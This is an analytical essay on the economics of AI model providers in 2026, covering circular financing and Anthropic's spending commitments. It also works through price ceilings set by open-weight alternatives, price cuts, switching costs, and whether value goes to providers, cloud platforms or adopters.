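Some suppliers give their customers money or guarantees that help them buy more, which critics call circular financing. For example, Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to another $25 billion in Anthropic, $5 billion of it immediately, and Anthropic also buys computing from Amazon (InterCapital, *Meet the father of Claude*).

The arrangement with Broadcom is less direct. Three banks and the investment firm Blackstone will fund a new company that buys Broadcom's chips and leases them to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom has agreed to cover losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic stops paying, so it will keep much of the risk even after it sells the chips.

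A model provider can also earn revenue from its own investors. SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, paid it $867 million in 2025, and Microsoft, another investor, paid it $303 million. If OpenAI counted all of this as sales, the two companies provided about 9% of its revenue.

Sales funded by circular financing are still real. If Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's computing, Amazon still has to supply the computing, and Anthropic can use it to serve customers. But Amazon's $5 billion of revenue is weak evidence of demand from adopters, and Amazon could lose both the investment and the customer if that demand is weaker than expected. The concern is smaller for Anthropic, whose customers already pay it more than it spends on computing, than it was for OpenAI in 2025.

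### Promises to suppliers and promises from customers

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, a total of $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045. Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so the first year's payments would take all of it if sales stopped growing.

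Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. In June 2026, it had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can reduce their use or leave at short notice. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars for the spending to pay off.

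Some of the commitments are flexible, such as the SpaceX contracts, which allow cancellation with 90 days' notice. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It could meet the first year's payments even if sales fell sharply, but it can make the payments due by 2030 only if adopters buy much more AI than they do today.

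## What decides how suppliers and users will split the value?

A model provider can charge a customer no more than the extra value its model provides over the customer's next-best option. On one broad measure, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about three months behind the leading paid models. This small gap holds down prices for routine work, but businesses still pay a premium to use the leading models for difficult work.

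### The most a provider can charge

Suppose the best model saves an adopter $100 on each job. An open-weight model saves $85 and costs $2 to run, so the adopter would gain $83 a job from it. The best model's provider can then charge at most $17 a job, because at any higher price the adopter would do better with the open-weight model. If the open-weight model improves to save $97, the maximum price falls to $5.

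| Per job | Best model saves | Alternative saves | Cost of using the alternative | Price ceiling | Adopter keeps at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 | $85 | $2 | $17 | $83 |
| Alternative improves | $100 | $97 | $2 | $5 | $95 |
| Both models improve by $12 | $112 | $97 | $2 | $17 | $95 |
| Alternative costs more to run | $100 | $85 | $10 | $25 | $75 |
| Switching costs $3 a job | $100 | $85 | $5 | $20 | $80 |

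The most a provider can charge depends on how much better its model is than the competing one. If both models become worth $12 more to the adopter, the provider can charge no more than before, and the adopter keeps the full $12.

The price may be well below the ceiling. The next-best choice is often another paid model, and two providers with equally good models could push the price down toward the cost of answering a request. If that cost is $6 a job, a provider with a ceiling of $5 cannot profitably do the job.

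### How close the alternatives are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail paid ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a paid model had reached its score on a broad index of AI tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best paid model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

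The gap between open-weight models and the leading models does not seem to be closing. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Open-weight models are improving quickly, but so are the leaders, which matches the case where the ceiling stays at $17.

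The lead is much larger for some tasks than for others. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which relies mostly on developers' own tests, Kimi K3 scores 88.3 on tasks in a computer terminal and OpenAI's Sol scores 88.8. On professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo rating points, which by the usual formula means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months.

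A small difference in scores can still be worth a lot of money. If the best model fails on 1% of jobs, the alternative fails on 2%, and each failure costs $1,000, the best model is worth an extra $10 a job. For an internal summary, where a failure might cost $5, the same difference is worth 5 cents.

### Where prices have fallen

If alternatives limit prices, prices should fall most where the alternatives are closest. The timeline of price changes in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) fits this pattern.

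| Model line | Input / output price per million tokens, June or July 2026 | Price at the end of September | Fall in output price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna (small) | $1 / $6 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 92% |
| OpenAI Sol | $5 / $30 | $2 / $10 | 67% |
| Anthropic Opus | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 | 20% |
| Anthropic Fable (largest) | $10 / $50 | $10 / $50 | 0% |

Luna competes with cheap open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in July. Without that cut, Luna would have offered less quality for the money than DeepSeek's V4 Pro. When Fable came out, no open-weight model matched it.

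Anthropic cut one of Fable's prices, the charge for rereading stored text, by 75%. Coding agents mostly reread stored text, and Woolf estimates that the cut lowers the cost of using the model by 70–75%. That estimate may be too high, because if stored text is 97% of an agent's tokens, new input 2% and output 1%, the bill falls by about 44%.

The two companies seem to be responding to each other. On 22 September they released cheaper models within hours of each other, and *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, as saying that their price war is reducing their ability to profit from AI. But a price cut reduces profit per token only if costs fall by less than the price. Both companies said they were passing on savings from more efficient models, but outsiders cannot yet check how much of each cut those savings covered.

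The price of the alternative can also rise. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3- to 4.6-fold in August. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices on the market are below the cost of serving the models. If so, those prices will have to rise eventually, and the most that leading providers can charge will rise with them. Open weights limit these increases because any company with suitable computers can offer the same model for slightly more than it costs to run.

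### Using several models at once

Many adopters already buy from more than one provider. In October, 44.8% of the US businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for any AI, according to Kharazian. At least 28.6% of the businesses must therefore have paid both companies, which is about half of those that paid for any AI.

Software developers can even choose a model for each request. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. High-volume workloads on the service use more than 30 models on average. Open-weight models handled 36% of the tokens in July but accounted for only 8.6% of the spending (Charles, 2026, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%*). The average open-weight token therefore cost about a sixth as much as the average token from other models.

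Developers pay more when mistakes matter. In May, Anthropic received 65% of all spending on Vercel's gateway and 70–80% of spending on what Vercel calls high-stakes uses, such as coding agents and back-office agents. The gateway's customers chose a service built for switching between models, so an ordinary company probably switches less. But Ramp's broader data also show a preference for leading models, with Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra accounting for 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7%.

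How hard it is to switch models depends on what they are used for. Woolf says a programmer can try another model by changing one setting, and concludes that model providers have little protection from competition. Huxiu, in *大模型的价格战，打到硅谷了* (2026), argues that switching is expensive once a company has built a model into its processes, which gives providers a reason to cut prices before customers settle on one. Both can be right, because a programmer can judge a new coding model in an afternoon, whereas an insurer would have to retest its claims process.

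Suppose the insurer spends $30,000 rewriting instructions and retesting. Over 10,000 jobs, that adds $3 per job, which raises the ceiling from $17 to $20. Over a million jobs, it adds only 3 cents per job. Large users therefore have more bargaining power. Providers also depend on them. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn in Ramp's data.

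Running an open-weight model can also cost more than the $2 in the example. In Mozilla's survey, developers' most common complaints about these models were the cost of infrastructure (27%), security and compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%). Only 17% said the models did not perform well enough. Hiring an extra engineer at $150,000 a year to run the model would add $15 to each of 10,000 jobs and raise the ceiling to $32. A small company can avoid most of this by renting the open-weight model from a hosting company.

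### Scarce computing and long contracts

An alternative model limits the leading provider's price only if adopters can get enough of it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Releasing the weights lets other companies host the model on their own computers, but those companies need chips too.

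A shortage of computing therefore raises the cost of the alternative, which raises the ceiling. The leading provider does not necessarily profit more, because it needs the same computing. If a shortage adds $8 to the cost of each job on either model, the ceiling rises from $17 to $25, but the whole increase goes to the owners of computing.

A contract can delay the effect of these changes. Suppose an adopter agrees to pay $17 a job for a year, and after six months a better alternative lowers the ceiling to $5. The adopter then pays $12 a job more than the new ceiling until the contract ends. Blockport's *Anthropic IPO positions Claude for enterprise customers* predicts that customers will ask for longer price guarantees. When prices are falling as fast as they did in 2026, a customer would do better with a price cap that still lets it benefit from cuts.

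### Would cheap tokens leave suppliers short of revenue?

In June, Slok argued that if token costs approach zero for most uses, there will not be enough revenue for all the largest cloud platforms, even if demand for computing surges. Apollo's *A Slower AI Payoff Would Be Everyone's Problem* (2026) adds that the platforms will have to meet their spending commitments and record depreciation on schedule, whether or not the revenue arrives on time.

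As AI gets cheaper, suppliers' revenue and adopters' bills will fall only if use grows too little to offset the price cuts. The usual argument against such a fall is that businesses will use much more AI when it costs less. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, makes this argument about demand for AI infrastructure.

Slok had made the same reply less than three weeks earlier, in Apollo's *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills*. He wrote that an index of total spending on language models had roughly doubled since late 2025, even though the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023. But according to the definition under the note's chart, the index measures the price per million tokens. If that definition is right, the average token bought had become about twice as expensive, probably because businesses moved to better models, and the index doesn't show whether total spending rose.

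On Vercel's gateway in July, the average price per token fell by 13.6% but token use rose by 59%, so spending rose by 37%. In Ramp's November update, the average price had fallen by 21% in a month, while October spending was up by only 1.65%. If both changes cover the same month, token use grew by about 29%, barely enough to offset the price cuts. The two datasets cover different customers, so they don't prove that demand became less responsive to price, but suppliers cannot count on July's growth continuing.

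The split also depends greatly on where new demand comes from. Customer support grew from 0.8% of classified AI spending in June to 13.3% in October, according to Kharazian, who thinks this work can often use cheaper models. Agents that run continuously could increase AI use much more, but Stevens found no rise in weekend use.

For cloud platforms, the amount of computing per token also matters. If businesses use ten times as many tokens but each needs a fifth of the computing, demand for computing only doubles. Slok's conclusion requires prices to keep falling faster than demand grows. That hasn't happened so far, though it nearly did in October.

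### Who is likely to keep the value?

PitchBook, which sells data and research to investors, thinks the leading model provider will win because customers pay for quality. The spending figures for high-stakes work support this. But a premium is only profitable if it covers the cost of training the next model, and a provider has about three months before open-weight models catch up. A rival may catch up within days, as when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. The two models have similar performance and the same input and output prices.

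Customers are also looking for cheaper options. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that open-weight models can now do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. The leading providers can probably keep charging more for the hardest work, but they will have to justify the higher price with each release.

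Others expect the owners of computing to keep most of the value. Marcellus' *Why Token Optimization Is a Gift to the Hyperscalers* compares model providers to carmakers and cloud platforms to the owners of a toll bridge that every trip crosses. If drivers switch from a Ferrari to a Honda, the carmaker earns less per car, but cheaper driving leads to more trips, so the bridge's owners collect more tolls.

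Owners of computing capacity can charge high rents only while it is scarce. The platform in the earlier depreciation example rents out its chips for $5 billion a year and spends $1.5 billion running them. Once it has bought the chips, renting them out for anything above $1.5 billion is better than leaving them idle. If platforms build too much capacity, rents could fall by up to 70% before owners switch anything off.

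If models become interchangeable, as Woolf expects, more of the value goes to adopters. In the opening example, the adopter's guaranteed gain rises from $83 to $95 a job when the alternative improves. But its competitors can buy the same models. If four identical firms pass on 80% of a shared saving, as in the Cournot example, customers get $9.60 of the extra $12 and the adopter keeps $2.40. Cheap AI is therefore likely to benefit customers more than adopters, except where an adopter has something its rivals can't get.

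Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025), in *Old Moats for New Models*, apply Teece's theory of complementary assets to AI. They argue that patents and secrecy will not keep new companies from building models for long, but that control of six other assets will:

- computing
- the ability to serve models to many users
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks and measures of performance
- large amounts of private training data
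- data from users, which improves the model and attracts more users

They expect a few large companies to control the models, while newcomers build applications on those models, much as they build apps for smartphones. One exception would be a "rogue" technology giant that gives its models away to weaken its rivals, and they had Meta in mind.

Events in 2026 fit part of this prediction. Moonshot's lack of computing power shows how much that asset matters, and SpaceXAI, which has plenty, saw its share of businesses in Ramp's data rise from 4.1% to 6.3% in October. But Moonshot and other Chinese developers did the most to keep the market open, rather than a single large American company. In August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of them, according to Mozilla. The wide choice of good models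 suggests that Azoulay and colleagues overestimated how easily large companies could keep others out.

Companies that use AI may also own scarce assets, such as loyal customers. Forward Future's *No, Anthropic Won't Be the Only Company Left* compares model providers to railways, and companies with loyal customers to Sears, the mail-order retailer. Sears used cheap transport to increase its sales from $750,000 in 1895 to $50 million in 1907. Sears was a very successful customer of the railways, and many other shops could use the same trains without growing as much. Still, the comparison fits the evidence on companies that adopt AI better than a theory in which only technology companies own scarce assets.

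### When a model provider enters its customers' markets

A provider can earn income beyond token sales by building its own application and competing with the companies that rent its models. OpenAI and Anthropic first did this on a large scale in coding, with Codex and Claude Code. Anthropic then moved into general office work with Claude Cowork, and Kharazian sees SpaceXAI following a similar path.

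The software company in the previous section charges $40 per user a month. It spends $4 on hosting and support and $8 on tokens, so it can't charge less than $12 without losing money. At an 85% gross margin, the token provider spends $1.20 to supply those tokens, so its own version of the product would cost it $5.20.

That advantage is smaller if the software company is already the provider's customer. For each user the provider takes from the software company, it loses $6.80 of profit on token sales, which brings the lowest price it would accept back to $12. If the software company rents a rival's model, the provider loses no token sales and could charge as little as $5.20. Model providers therefore have the most reason to compete with companies that use a rival's model.

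Investors took this threat seriously in 2026. In March, Apollo (2026) reported that business software companies' revenue multiples had fallen by 38% amid fears of AI disruption. A revenue multiple is a company's value divided by its annual revenue, so it can fall while sales are still growing. The drop reflected investors' expectations rather than sales the companies had already lost.

Later earnings are a better test, but a slow one. If customers sign three-year contracts, about a third come up for renewal each year. Even if a quarter of those customers left, the company would lose only about 8% of its revenue over the first year, and new sales or higher prices could hide the loss. Strong earnings in the rest of 2026 would therefore not prove investors wrong, and weak earnings could reflect the cost of adding AI features rather than lost customers. Renewal rates and revenue from existing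 customers would be clearer evidence.

Spending data show some movement toward AI companies. In September, The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software* reported that AI providers accounted for 8% of spending in data from Zip, which sells purchasing software. But those providers include Cursor and Sierra, which sell applications, so the 8% is not all going to model providers. The share alone also doesn't show that older software companies lost sales. If customers kept spending $100 with their existing suppliers and added $8.70 for AI, AI's share would be 8% even though the existing suppliers had lost no sales.

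A software company is probably safest if it holds records that customers would find hard to move, such as years of payroll or patient data. A model provider can copy its screens and report-writing much more easily. Customers can also copy these features with a coding agent, so even if no model provider enters the market, the company can charge no more than the extra value its product offers over what customers could build themselves.
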